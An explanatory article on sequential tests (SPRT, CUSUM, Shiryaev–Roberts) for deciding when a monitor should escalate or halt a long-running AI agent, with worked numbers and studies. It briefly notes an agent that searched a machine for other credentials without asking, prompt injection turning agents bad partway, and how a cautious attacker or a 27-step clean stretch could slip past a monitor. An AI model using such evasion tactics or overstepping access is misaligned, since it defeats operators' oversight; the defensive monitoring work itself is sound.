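# Sequential tests for deciding when to escalate or halt a long-running AI agent

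## Why a long trajectory needs more than a threshold on each step

Sequential analysis is the branch of statistics for evidence that arrives one piece at a time. In an ordinary test, an investigator fixes the sample size in advance and analyses the data once, at the end. A sequential test lets the investigator check the evidence after every observation and either stop with a decision or wait for the next one. Statisticians developed these methods for munitions testing and factory inspection in the 1940s and 1950s. Researchers have recently applied them to AI agents, which also act one step at a time.

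An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a command, reading a file or querying a website, and using what it observes to choose the next one. Its trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations on one task. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) reports that agents now run for hundreds of steps with little or no human supervision, and that operators decide when to step in using simple rules such as turn limits and keyword filters. These rules can stop a run that would have succeeded or let a failing one continue.

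A monitor is a second system, often another language model, that reads the trajectory as it grows and attaches a number to each step or to the trajectory so far. This number is the suspicion score, and a higher score is more worrying. (Many published monitors run the scale the other way, as a probability that all is well. Flipping it changes nothing of substance.)

The operator still has to decide how to act on the score. The options are to let the agent continue, run a slower and more expensive monitor over the same steps, ask a human, pause the agent, or halt it permanently. Escalation means choosing any option that brings closer scrutiny. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the amount of monitoring an agent needs on the stakes of its actions, how easily someone could undo them, and what its design lets it do. An agent that drafts a biography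 needs less monitoring than one that transfers money or deletes records.

### How false alarms compound

The obvious rule is to pick a threshold and raise an alarm at the first step whose score exceeds it. Suppose 5% of perfectly harmless steps exceed the threshold, which sounds tolerable. A harmless step then stays below it with probability 0.95, and ten independent harmless steps all stay below it with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.60. So 40% of harmless ten-step trajectories set off an alarm. Over twenty steps it is 64%. In general, with a per-step rate of *a* and *n* independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ:

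| Harmless steps | 5% per step | 2% per step | 0.4% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 18% | 4% |
| 20 | 64% | 33% | 8% |
| 50 | 92% | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 87% | 33% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 98% | 55% |

Real steps are not independent. If an odd but legitimate task trips the monitor repeatedly, the false alarms are concentrated in a few trajectories, so the true share of trajectories with a false alarm can be well below the figure in the table. It can never exceed *n* times *a*, but for long trajectories that limit is too high to be reassuring.

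The 0.4% column comes from a working monitor, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. A fast first stage blocks 8.5% of benign actions. A second stage reasons at more length about the flagged actions and lowers that rate to 0.4%, measured on 10,000 real actions from the company's staff. The tradeoff is that the full pipeline lets through 17% of the dangerous actions in a small set of 52 real ones. Even at 0.4%, a rule that ended the session at the first block would, under the independence assumption, cut short more than half of all harmless sessions with 200 checked actions.

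Anthropic avoids this by letting the agent continue after a block. The agent receives a refusal and looks for another approach, and only three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, bring in a human (or terminate the process if no human is there). This is a rough sequential rule, because it acts on accumulated blocks. However, actions that pass the check never reduce the total. If 0.4% of harmless actions are blocked, a harmless session reaches its twentieth block after about 5,000 checked actions on average.

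False alarms also tire the people who review them. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers approve or refuse an agent's commands, and replaced one command in each session with a plainly dangerous one. The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more permission prompts. These prompts were routine requests, not alarms, so the rates don't apply directly to a reviewer who sees only flagged steps. But a reviewer whose monitor flags most harmless trajectories is in much the same position as the testers.

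Raising the threshold on each step can make false alarms rare, but the monitor then misses more behaviour that is only mildly suspicious at each step. Suppose the scores of harmless steps follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 (about two thirds of them lie between −1 and 1), and the scores of bad steps follow the same curve centred on 1, so the two overlap heavily. To keep the chance of a false alarm over a ten-step trajectory at 5%, the per-step threshold must be about 2.57. If all ten steps are bad, the chance that at least one crosses that threshold is only 45%. Adding up the ten scores and checking the total once, with the same 5% allowance, catches the bad trajectory 94% of the time. The second rule does better with the same monitor because it uses all ten scores, while the per-step rule depends only on the highest. *Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) makes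 the same point about attacks on agents, arguing that a detector's threshold cannot be set low enough to catch each mildly suspicious step while keeping the false positive rate usable.

An error rate set for one step should not be expected to hold over two hundred, but an operator can still use a single threshold. The operator can account for how errors compound across steps by choosing the threshold based on the worst score in each of many complete past trajectories. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) found a rule of this kind competitive with sequential tests.

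### The terms of a test

The benign hypothesis, or null hypothesis, is that the trajectory is behaving normally, and a test looks for evidence against it. The meaning of "normal" depends on the application. Chen and colleagues label each trajectory by whether its complete record shows that it needed intervention, and the monitor has to predict that label from part of the record.

The false alarm rate is the probability that a benign trajectory raises an alarm at any point before it ends. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines it as the chance that the evidence ever crosses the threshold, however long the agent runs. The paper reports that a naive rule, a raw threshold meant to give a 40% false alarm rate, gave 60% on one set of questions.

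Keeping the false alarm rate low is trivial on its own, since a monitor that never raises an alarm has a rate of zero. The other half of the bargain is power, the probability that a bad trajectory does raise an alarm before it ends. Timing matters too, because an alarm on the last step may come after the damage. Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of bad behaviour and the alarm. (Schirmer and colleagues count it a little differently, as the fraction of the sequence already complete when a correct alarm comes.)

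A stopping rule specifies in advance when to stop and act. Formally, the decision to stop at a given step must depend only on what has happened up to that step. "Stop when the third tool call fails" meets this requirement, but "Stop just before the agent deletes the database" does not, because following it requires knowing the future.

### Weighing a single step

Adding up raw suspicion scores worked in the bell-curve example because of the particular curves. The general method is to convert each observation into a log-likelihood ratio and add those up. This ratio is the logarithm of how much more probable the observation is under bad behaviour than under benign, so it is positive when the observation is more probable under bad behaviour and negative when it is less probable. Logarithms are convenient because the probabilities of independent steps multiply, so their logarithms add. When steps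 depend on one another, the sum is still correct if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) writes the general case this way.

A yes-or-no monitor might flag 2% of benign steps and 10% of bad ones. It misses 90% of bad steps, but this kind of weakness is realistic. Chen and colleagues describe a monitor that flags a step when the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails. This happens occasionally in good runs and doesn't happen at every step of bad ones.

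A flag from the monitor is 0.10 / 0.02 = 5 times as probable under bad behaviour, and the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61. A step with no flag is 0.90 / 0.98 = 0.918 times as probable, and the logarithm of that is −0.085. The total starts at zero, rises by 1.61 for every flag, and falls by 0.085 for every step without one.

Suppose ten steps contain two flags. The total is 2 × 1.61 − 8 × 0.085, or about 2.54, so the whole record is roughly 12.7 times as probable if the agent is misbehaving as if it is not. The odds that the agent is misbehaving also depend on how common misbehavior is. If only one trajectory in a thousand is bad, this one is still very probably benign. A single flag is weak evidence, since nineteen quiet steps cancel it.

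On average a bad trajectory gains 0.10 × 1.61 − 0.90 × 0.085 = 0.084 per step. This average is the KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) of the bad behaviour from the benign. In general it is the average log-likelihood ratio gained per step when the first of two distributions is the true one, and for a yes-or-no monitor that flags a fraction *p* of steps under the first and *q* under the second, it is

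*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

The KL divergence changes when the two distributions are swapped. A benign trajectory's log-likelihood ratio falls by an average of 0.051 per step, which is the KL divergence of benign from bad. Although each step provides little evidence, the totals separate over time. After fifty steps, a typical bad trajectory with five flags has a total of about +4.2, while a typical benign one with a single flag has a total of about −2.6.

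KL divergence therefore measures how fast a monitor collects evidence. Doubling it roughly halves the number of steps needed to reach the same total. If a monitor responds identically to bad and benign steps, the divergence and every update are zero, so adding up the updates doesn't help. Corll calls accumulation a "margin amplifier" for this reason.

### Three questions that need different tests

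The running total above assumes that a trajectory is either bad from its first step or never bad. This assumption suits the question of whether a trajectory will fail. Sadhuka and colleagues frame that question as one in which scores from trajectories that end in a correct answer follow one distribution, scores from those that end in a wrong answer follow another, and the test is used to identify which distribution the scores come from in as few steps as possible.

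Inspectors of manufactured goods had faced a version of this problem since at least 1929, when, according to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, Dodge and Romig proposed drawing a second sample from a batch only if the first gave an equivocal result. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020) traces the full theory to the Statistical Research Group, a wartime body at Columbia University whose members included Milton Friedman and Abraham Wald. A navy captain had complained to W. Allen Wallis, the group's director of research, that fixed-size firing trials were wasteful because a seasoned officer could often tell after a few hundred rounds how the trial would come out. Wallis and Friedman could not solve the problem and took it to Wald. His *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) presented a solution,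 the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which adds up log-likelihood ratios until the sum is high or low enough to reach a decision.

Often, however, the worry is that a sound trajectory has turned bad partway. An agent may work properly for 150 steps and then read a web page containing planted instructions (prompt injection). Or, as in one incident Anthropic describes, it may hit a login error and, without asking, start searching the machine for other credentials, which may have been meant for a different task. The plain running total is slow to detect such a change. With the 2% and 10% monitor, 150 benign steps lower the total to about −7.7 on average. Misbehavior then raises it by an average of only 0.084 per step, so the agent would have to misbehave for some 90 steps just to bring it back to zero.

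Factories had this problem too, since a machine that has run accurately for months can drift out of adjustment overnight. Walter Shewhart's control chart, the standard at the time, compared each measurement with fixed limits, much like a per-step threshold, and was poor at detecting small shifts. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, now called CUSUM, which adds up the evidence of a shift but keeps the total from falling below zero. Because of this floor, earlier good behaviour cannot offset later evidence of a problem.

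Unlike a shell or a lathe, someone who uses an agent to do harm may be trying to get past the inspector. This raises the stakes and also changes the statistics. In the first two questions, "bad" has a fixed profile, such as a flag on 10% of steps, but an adversary can choose the profile. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) models this by letting the adversary set the probability of a harmful event at each step, based on everything that has happened so far.

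Accumulating scores still helps the defender as long as the attack leaves some trace. *SafeDream* (2026) applies Page's method to conversations that lead a chatbot towards harmful output over several turns. It builds on the observation that the risk score of any one turn is weak and noisy, while the accumulated scores of a real attack climb steadily. But whether the total climbs depends on the weights. In the 2% and 10% example, it rises on average only if the monitor flags more than about 5% of steps. If a cautious attacker draws flags on only 3% of steps, 1.5 times the benign rate, the total drifts downwards and the trajectory looks more innocent as it gets longer.

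## The sequential probability ratio test

A running total of log-likelihood ratios becomes a test once the operator decides how high it must climb before an alarm and how low it must sink before the agent goes free. Wald derived both limits from two error rates that the operator chooses in advance. One is α, the highest acceptable false alarm rate. The other is β, the highest acceptable probability of clearing a trajectory that is in fact bad, so the intended power is 1 − β. The SPRT then runs as follows:

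1. Set the total to zero before the first step.
2. After each step, add that step's log-likelihood ratio.
3. If the total is at or above log((1 − β)/α), stop and raise an alarm.
4. If the total is at or below log(β/(1 − α)), stop and clear the agent.
5. Otherwise wait for the next step.

Take the monitor that flags 2% of benign steps and 10% of bad ones, with α = 0.01 and β = 0.10. The upper boundary is log(0.90/0.01), or 4.50, and the lower boundary is log(0.10/0.99), or −2.29. A flag adds 1.61 and a quiet step subtracts 0.085. Three flags in a row take the total to 4.83 and raise an alarm, while 27 quiet steps in a row take it to −2.30 and clear the agent. For this monitor the whole test fits in a small table:

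| Flags so far | Alarm if the latest flag came by step | Cleared at step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 27 |
| 1 | – | 47 |
| 2 | – | 67 |
| 3 | 6 | 87 |
| 4 | 26 | 107 |
| 5 | 46 | 127 |
| 6 | 66 | 147 |

Both limits allow one more flag for every 20 steps, which matches the break-even flag rate of about 5%.

### Why the boundaries control the errors

The MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) give a short proof of the bounds on the two error rates. The upper boundary, before taking the logarithm, is B = (1 − β)/α. The test raises an alarm only when the sequence of steps so far is at least B times as probable under bad behaviour as under benign behaviour. Summing the probabilities of all such sequences shows that a bad agent is at least B times as likely to set off an alarm as a benign one. The false alarm rate is therefore at most the power divided by B. The same reasoning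 at the lower boundary, A = β/(1 − α), shows that the miss rate is at most A times the probability of clearing a benign agent.

If the total always landed exactly on a boundary, both inequalities would be equalities, and solving them would give error rates of exactly α and β. In practice the last step usually carries the total past the boundary, which statisticians call overshoot. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, list the bounds that still hold. The false alarm rate is at most α/(1 − β), the miss rate is at most β/(1 − α), and their sum is at most α + β. So at least one rate meets its target, but the other may not.

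In the example these limits are 1.1% and 10.1%, barely above the targets. Following every possible pattern of flags through the table gives actual rates of about 0.6% and 9.9%. Each quiet step lowers the total only slightly, so the total hardly overshoots the lower boundary, but a flag can carry it well past the upper one. As a result, the test has a lower false alarm rate than the operator asked for and takes longer than necessary to raise an alarm.

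An operator who wants both guarantees to hold strictly can use log(1/α) and log β instead. In the example, this moves the boundaries to 4.61 and −2.30, and clearing a flawless agent takes 28 steps instead of 27. Fischer and Ramdas also show how to recover some of the evidence that overshoot wastes. Because evidence beyond the boundary has no further use, their method scales up each step's likelihood ratio as far as the false alarm guarantee allows. The resulting test never stops later than the strict version. In their simulations, it needed fewer observations than the test with Wald's approximate boundaries, which at least two SPRT software packages use unmodified.

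### How long the test takes

Wald's identity gives the test's average length. If the steps are independent and follow the same distribution, the expected total when the test stops equals the expected number of steps multiplied by the expected gain per step. This holds even though the test uses the data to decide when to stop. Whether the test reaches step 40, for example, depends only on the earlier steps, so reaching it gives no information about what step 40 will show.

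The expected gain per step is the KL divergence, 0.0843 for a bad agent in the example. Ignoring overshoot, the final total is 4.50 with probability 0.90 and −2.29 with probability 0.10. The average length for a bad agent is therefore

(0.90 × 4.50 − 0.10 × 2.29) / 0.0843 ≈ 45 steps.

A benign agent loses 0.0513 per step on average and ends at −2.29 with probability 0.99, which gives

(0.99 × 2.29 − 0.01 × 4.50) / 0.0513 ≈ 43 steps.

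Overshoot raises the first figure to about 52 and hardly changes the second. A fixed-length test with nearly the same error rates needs 91 steps, roughly twice as many as the SPRT, and raises an alarm if there are six or more flags.

The number of steps the test takes varies widely around the average. 58% of benign trajectories have no flag in their first 27 steps and are cleared at that point, while others stay between the boundaries for well over a hundred steps. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, simulated a version with only an upper boundary to detect a coin that lands heads 65% of the time instead of 50%. With the boundary set for a 5% false alarm rate, the formula predicted an average of 65.6 tosses. The average over 200,000 runs was 68.2, with a standard deviation of 53.2. An operator who plans around the average delay should expect many detections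 to take twice as long.

### What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

The SPRT owes much of its standing to a theorem that Wald and Wolfowitz proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948). If another test, sequential or not, has false alarm and miss rates no higher than an SPRT's actual rates, it needs at least as many steps on average as the SPRT, both when the agent is benign and when it is bad. Such a test therefore can't reach a decision sooner than the SPRT on bad agents, on average, even if it takes longer on benign ones.

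The theorem assumes exactly two possible distributions of scores, both fully known, and that each step's score is drawn independently from the same one of them. It compares tests at the SPRT's actual error rates, which differ from the α and β used in Wald's formulas. So, as Fischer and Ramdas point out, a test with the approximate boundaries need not be the shortest that meets the operator's targets.

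It also covers only average length, and only under the two distributions specified in advance. An agent flagged on 5% of steps fits neither. By a similar approximation, the example test takes about 75 steps on such an agent, longer than under either specified distribution, and raises an alarm roughly a third of the time. Gary Lorden's 2-SPRT, which Tartakovsky and colleagues review, combines two one-sided tests to keep the average length short in such intermediate cases.

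Independence is the assumption that agents most clearly violate. Tartakovsky and colleagues note that the optimality proof fails without it. However, Tze Leung Lai showed in 1981 that the SPRT remains close to optimal for dependent data as the error rates approach zero, provided the average log-likelihood ratio per step converges quickly enough.

### When the bad behaviour is not the one assumed

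To compute a log-likelihood ratio, the operator has to guess the probability distribution of bad behaviour, since nobody knows it precisely for an AI agent. The false alarm guarantee comes from comparing each sequence's probability under this guess with its probability under benign behaviour, so it holds even for a poor guess, as long as the benign distribution is right. The test's power to detect bad behaviour, however, depends on the guess being reasonably good.

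Polson and colleagues give the formula. When the real behaviour differs from the assumed one, the total changes on average by

KL(real, benign) − KL(real, assumed)

per step. The total climbs if the assumed bad behaviour describes the agent better than the benign hypothesis does, and sinks if it describes the agent worse.

If the operator assumes a 10% flag rate but the agent draws flags on 30% of steps, the total rises by 0.42 per step and the alarm comes much sooner than the operator planned. The total would rise by 0.58 per step if the operator had assumed 30%, so the wrong guess makes the rise about a quarter slower. For the cautious attacker who draws flags on only 3% of steps, the total falls by 0.034 per step. The test usually clears such an agent and raises an alarm on only about one trajectory in twenty. The test's nominal power of 90% applies only to an agent with a 10% flag rate.

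One remedy is to pick several possible flag rates, say 3%, 5%, 10% and 30%, compute the likelihood ratio for each, and average the four ratios (not their logarithms). The average is itself a likelihood ratio, comparing benign behaviour with a bad agent whose flag rate was drawn at random from the four before it started, so the argument for the boundaries still applies. Averaging loses little evidence, because the average is never less than a quarter of the largest ratio. Its logarithm is therefore at most log 4, or 1.39, below that of the largest ratio, which amounts to about 16 steps of evidence for the agent with a 10% flag rate.

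With a mixture, the total drifts upward for the 3% agent by only 0.0022 per step, so reaching the alarm would take about two thousand steps. The miss rate also holds only on average over the four rates. With equal weights, a 10% average could mean missing one of the four kinds of agent as much as 40% of the time.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) reports a simulation that tested whether bell-curve data had a mean of zero when the true mean was 0.3. In large enough samples, a mixture over means from 0 to 0.6 gathered evidence at the same rate as a test set to the true mean, and so did tests that re-estimated the mean from earlier observations. A similar simulation in *Improved thresholds for e-values* (2024) compared a mixture with two tests that each assumed a wrong mean. The mixture overtook them only after about 600 observations. Many agent tasks end well before that, so a test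 based on a decent guess from past incidents may work better than a broad mixture.

Following whichever guess currently looks best, by taking the maximum of the ratios instead of the average, breaks the false alarm guarantee. Polson and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and two bets, one that it always lands heads and one that it always lands tails. After one toss, one of the two ratios equals 2 whichever way the coin lands, so the maximum suggests bias even though the coin is fair.

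### When the trajectory ends first

The SPRT always reaches a decision if the number of steps is unlimited. The MIT notes prove that the probability that the test is still running after *n* steps shrinks geometrically with *n*. But many agents finish their tasks before the total reaches either boundary.

If a bad trajectory in the example ends after 50 steps, the test has raised an alarm in 52% of cases, cleared the agent in 8%, and reached no decision in 40%. If the trajectory lasts 100 steps, the test raises an alarm in 81% of cases. It reaches the 90% power that the operator asked for only on longer trajectories.

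The operator has to decide in advance how to treat a trajectory that ends before the test reaches a decision. If it counts as benign, stopping early can only lower the false alarm rate (to about 0.3% at 50 steps), but the power is only 52%. Counting it as an alarm raises the power to 92%, but it also raises the false alarm rate from under 1% to about 20%, because about 20% of benign trajectories are still undecided at 50 steps. That rate may be tolerable if an alarm only triggers a quick second check. An operator who knows that tasks last about 50 steps can do better by lowering the upper boundary, which increases power, until the false alarm rate over 50 steps rises to 1%.

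### Two applications to language models

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used the SPRT to decide when to stop a debate between language models. Three models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answered the same question, criticised one another's answers and answered again. After each round, a judge model scored from 0 to 1 how closely the answers agreed, and each round's score counted as one observation. Crossing the upper boundary meant that the debate had converged on something useful and could stop. Morandi set both error rates to 5%, which put the boundaries at ±2.94, and capped debates at eight rounds. The score distributions, one for debates that ended in a right answer and one for those that ended in a wrong answer, came from 40 separate questions per benchmark.

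On 200 grade-school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K benchmark, the test stopped after 1.01 rounds on average. It used 4.06 model calls per question, compared with 15 for a fixed five-round debate, and its accuracy was 97%, compared with 99% for the debate. A majority vote among the three models, with no debate, also reached 99% and used only three calls per question. The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, but the test mostly saved model calls on a debate that was not helping.

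The test was also hardly sequential. In the example that Morandi traces, full agreement in the first round added 266.7 to the total, about ninety times what the boundary required, so one score was enough to reach a decision. That value depends on the distribution of scores in failed debates, and at 99% accuracy, a set of 40 questions would usually contain at most one failure from which to estimate that distribution.

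On 200 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, the judge's scores averaged 0.93 in debates that ended correctly and 0.95 in those that ended incorrectly, because the models agreed with one another whether they were right or wrong. The KL divergence was close to zero, so the running total barely moved and 99.5% of debates ran to the eight-round cap. The test used about 32 calls per question, roughly double the number in the fixed debate, for about the same accuracy (94.2% against 93.8%). Morandi points out that the problem was already visible in the 40 calibration questions. Anyone planning to run an SPRT on an agent monitor can check for it first by estimating the KL divergence from past trajectories, dividing the height of the boundary by it, and seeing whether the result is shorter than a typical task. This gives a low estimate of the test's length. In one of Morandi's simulations,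 where a single round contributed about two thirds of the distance to the boundary, Wald's formula predicted 1.33 rounds for debates that had converged, but the simulated average was 2.34.

Another round of debate uses a few more model calls and changes nothing outside the debate, whereas an agent's next step may send an email or delete a file. Debates are also meant to move models from disagreement to agreement, so the condition being tested is meant to change during the test. This did not matter on GSM8K, because nearly every debate stopped after the first round.

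Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, applied the SPRT to regression testing, which checks whether a change to an agent's prompt, tools or underlying model has made it worse. The tester runs the agent on the same task again and again and marks each run as a pass or a fail. One observation is therefore a complete run. The benign hypothesis is that the pass rate is still at least, say, 90%, and the alternative is that it has dropped to 80% or below. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs in either case, against about 109 for Bhardwaj's fixed-size test. (Bhardwaj's own worked example puts the average for a worsened agent at 34, which the formula does not reproduce.)

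The experiment covered four models and three kinds of task: online shopping, customer support and writing code. It repeated the test 25 times for each of ten combinations of model and task. The SPRT stopped after 22 runs every time, while the fixed design used 100, a saving of 78%. The stopping point never varied because the agents passed every run, and an unbroken string of passes always reaches the lower boundary after the same number of runs, just as 27 quiet steps always clear an agent in the monitoring example.

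The result therefore shows how quickly the SPRT can approve an agent that never fails, but not how well it detects one that has got worse. Bhardwaj reports a detection power of 0.00 for both the SPRT and the fixed test because the pass rate never dropped, and says experiments with deliberately introduced faults are still in preparation.

Repeated runs suit Wald's assumptions far better than the steps of one trajectory do. Each run starts afresh, so independence is plausible (unless the provider caches responses or updates the model partway through), and the tester can always start another. Each step in a trajectory depends on earlier ones, and there is only one trajectory to watch. A run is also marked pass or fail only after it ends, which is too late to halt it. Bhardwaj notes that the study did not evaluate agents that take hundreds of steps.

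### The danger of clearing an agent early

Both studies stop early to save money, which was the purpose in munitions testing because every observation destroyed a shell. An agent, however, takes its steps whether or not anyone scores them, so clearing it early saves the operator only the cost of running the monitor. The Wald–Wolfowitz theorem guarantees that the test clears benign agents as quickly as possible on average, but the operator may have little use for that speed.

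Clearance is also unsafe, because the test assumes that a trajectory is good throughout or bad throughout. Under that assumption, 27 quiet steps are good evidence about step 150. But if the agent reads a web page with planted instructions at step 150, its first 27 steps are no evidence of what it will do next, and an operator who stopped monitoring at step 27 won't see it. An attacker who knows the rule has an even easier time, because behaving well for 27 steps ends monitoring for the rest of the task.

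The operator could remove the lower boundary and never clear an agent. By Ville's inequality, an upper boundary of log(1/α), or 4.61 for α = 0.01, then keeps the false alarm rate at or below 1% however long the agent runs. Fischer and Ramdas note that a version of the optimality theorem also holds for this kind of one-sided test, so no test with the same false alarm rate takes fewer steps on average to detect an agent that was bad from the start.

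An agent that turns bad later is still hard to catch. After 150 benign steps, it takes roughly 146 bad steps on average to bring the total up to 4.61. A 200-step task would end long before that. Another option is to start a new test each time the old one clears the agent. This keeps the total from falling without limit, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so α no longer bounds the false-alarm rate for the whole trajectory. CUSUM is the limiting case, restarting whenever the total would fall below zero.

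## Detecting that an agent has turned bad partway

Suppose an agent works properly for 400 steps, then reads a web page containing planted instructions and misbehaves from then on. With the monitor that flags 2% of good steps and 10% of bad ones, the plain sum of log-likelihood ratios averages about −20.5 when the misbehavior starts. It then takes about 300 bad steps to reach the SPRT's upper boundary of 4.50, which is longer than many whole tasks.

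### The CUSUM recursion

Page's CUSUM uses the same log-likelihood ratios and adds a floor. If Z is the log-likelihood ratio of the latest step, the total W changes by the rule

W (new) = max(0, W (old) + Z),

starting from zero, and the detector raises an alarm the first time W reaches a threshold h. A quiet step at zero leaves the total at zero. During a long benign stretch, the total is at zero about 60% of the time and averages about 0.5. An agent that turns bad at step 400 therefore starts from nearly the same place as one that turns bad at step 10.

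Resetting the total to zero lets CUSUM search every possible starting point for the change while storing only one number. Nobody knows when the agent turned bad, if it did. One could treat each step so far as the possible starting point, add up the log-likelihood ratios from there to the present, and keep the largest sum. CUSUM computes exactly this maximum, or zero if every sum is negative. To see why, suppose W is this value at the previous step and Z is the new log-likelihood ratio. The best sum up to the present step either extends the previous one, giving W + Z, or starts afresh, giving Z. Extending is at least as good because W is never negative. If W + Z is negative, no starting point offers any evidence of a change, so the total returns to zero.

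With a threshold of 9.21, the search over the example monitor's flags raises an alarm as soon as the last 11 steps contain at least six flags, the last 31 contain at least seven, or the last 51 contain at least eight. The window grows by about twenty steps for each further flag. The number of quiet steps before the window doesn't affect the alarm.

The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* explains that Page developed the rule from the restarted SPRT and suggested on intuitive grounds that the lower boundary should be zero. Later proofs showed that zero is the best choice. The chapter also shows that, after an alarm, the step following the last reset is the maximum likelihood estimate of when the change happened, so a reviewer can start reading there. In the example, the total leaves zero only on a flag, so the estimate always falls on a flagged step. The agent may have turned bad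 several steps earlier without being flagged, or just after the flagged step if that flag was harmless.

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) uses this estimate to find where an attacker's added text begins inside a prompt. Its CUSUM reads one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and tracks how uncertain the model is about the next one. On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the CUSUM's alarms fell inside the added text, compared with 17–46% for detectors that score fixed windows of text.

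### Average run length against delay

A CUSUM never permanently classifies an agent as benign. If a benign agent ran forever, chance clusters of flags would eventually trigger a false alarm with probability one. The usual guarantee therefore concerns the average run length, which is the expected number of steps before a false alarm if the agent never changes. This differs from a guarantee on the false alarm rate per trajectory.

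The detection delay is harder to define, because it depends on when the change comes and on what the monitor saw before it. Tartakovsky and colleagues note that among rules with the same average run length, no single rule has the shortest delay for every change point. Lorden's *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) uses the worst-case delay, which combines the least favourable change point with the least favourable history before it. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the total at zero. This standard is pessimistic, but it suits agents because a malicious page can appear at any step, and an attacker may have some influence over which one.

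Lorden showed that a threshold of log γ gives an average run length of at least γ. As γ grows, the worst-case delay approaches

log γ / KL,

where KL is the KL divergence of bad behaviour from benign. No rule with the same average run length can improve on this to first order. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes the device behind his proof, which treats a change detector as a collection of one-sided tests. If the operator starts a new one-sided SPRT with an upper boundary of log γ at every step and acts on the first copy to cross, the result is CUSUM. By Ville's inequality, each copy has at most one chance in γ of ever giving a false alarm, so the average wait for the first one is at least γ steps.

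For an average run length of at least 10,000 steps, the threshold is log 10,000, or 9.21, and the delay for the example monitor is about 9.21 / 0.0843 = 109 steps. The table shows how the delay changes with the target, and how it compares with a monitor that flags 30% of bad steps:

| Average run length, at least | Threshold | Delay, 2% and 10% monitor | Delay, 2% and 30% monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
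| 1,000 | 6.91 | 82 steps | 12 steps |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 109 steps | 16 steps |
| 100,000 | 11.51 | 137 steps | 20 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 164 steps | 24 steps |

Making false alarms ten times rarer costs the weaker monitor only 27 steps. Improving the monitor is worth far more than adjusting the threshold.

Lorden's result leaves open whether some other rule does slightly better at realistic values of γ. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion. For any γ, if the operator sets the CUSUM threshold so that the average run length is exactly γ, no rule with an average run length of at least γ has a shorter worst-case delay. Like the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem, this result assumes that steps are independent and that the operator knows the score distributions, in this case those before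 and after the change.

A threshold of log γ is often much higher than the operator needs. For the example monitor, a threshold of 9.21 gives an actual average run length of roughly 350,000 steps between false alarms, about 35 times the guaranteed figure. The guarantee is this loose because a flag tends to carry the total well past the threshold, and because copies of the test that started a few steps apart tend to cross together, so the simple bound counts the same false alarm many times. The delay formula is much closer to the actual worst-case average delay, which is about 105 steps. An operator who needs an average of only 10,000 steps between false alarms could lower the threshold to about 5.7, which would cut the delay to a little over 60 steps.

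### Adding up the starting points

CUSUM picks the single most suspicious starting point. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them. If L is the likelihood ratio of the latest step (5 for a flag and 0.918 for a quiet step in the example), the rule is

R (new) = (1 + R (old)) × L,

starting from zero, with an alarm when R reaches a threshold A. The 1 brings in the present step as a new possible starting point.

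On a benign step the expected value of L is exactly one, so R rises by one per step on average. When the detector stops, the expected value of R therefore equals the expected number of steps taken. R is at least A at an alarm, so the average run length is at least A. The same bound holds for a CUSUM with threshold log A. R is a sum of likelihood ratios and CUSUM tracks only the largest of them, so this CUSUM can never raise an alarm before a Shiryaev–Roberts detector with threshold A.

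In the example, R settles at 11.25 after a long quiet stretch, and four successive flags then raise it to 61, 311, 1,561 and 7,811. If the operator tunes both detectors to an average run length of about 10,000 steps, each raises an alarm on the fourth consecutive flag. They differ mainly in which measure of delay they keep short. Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, replaced Lorden's doubly pessimistic criterion with the expected delay given that no false alarm has yet occurred, and derived an almost optimal rule of the Shiryaev–Roberts kind. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) explains that CUSUM is best on Lorden's worst case, while Shiryaev–Roberts is best on a measure that sums the delays over all possible change points. The choice probably matters little for an agent monitor whose score distributions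 are themselves rough estimates.

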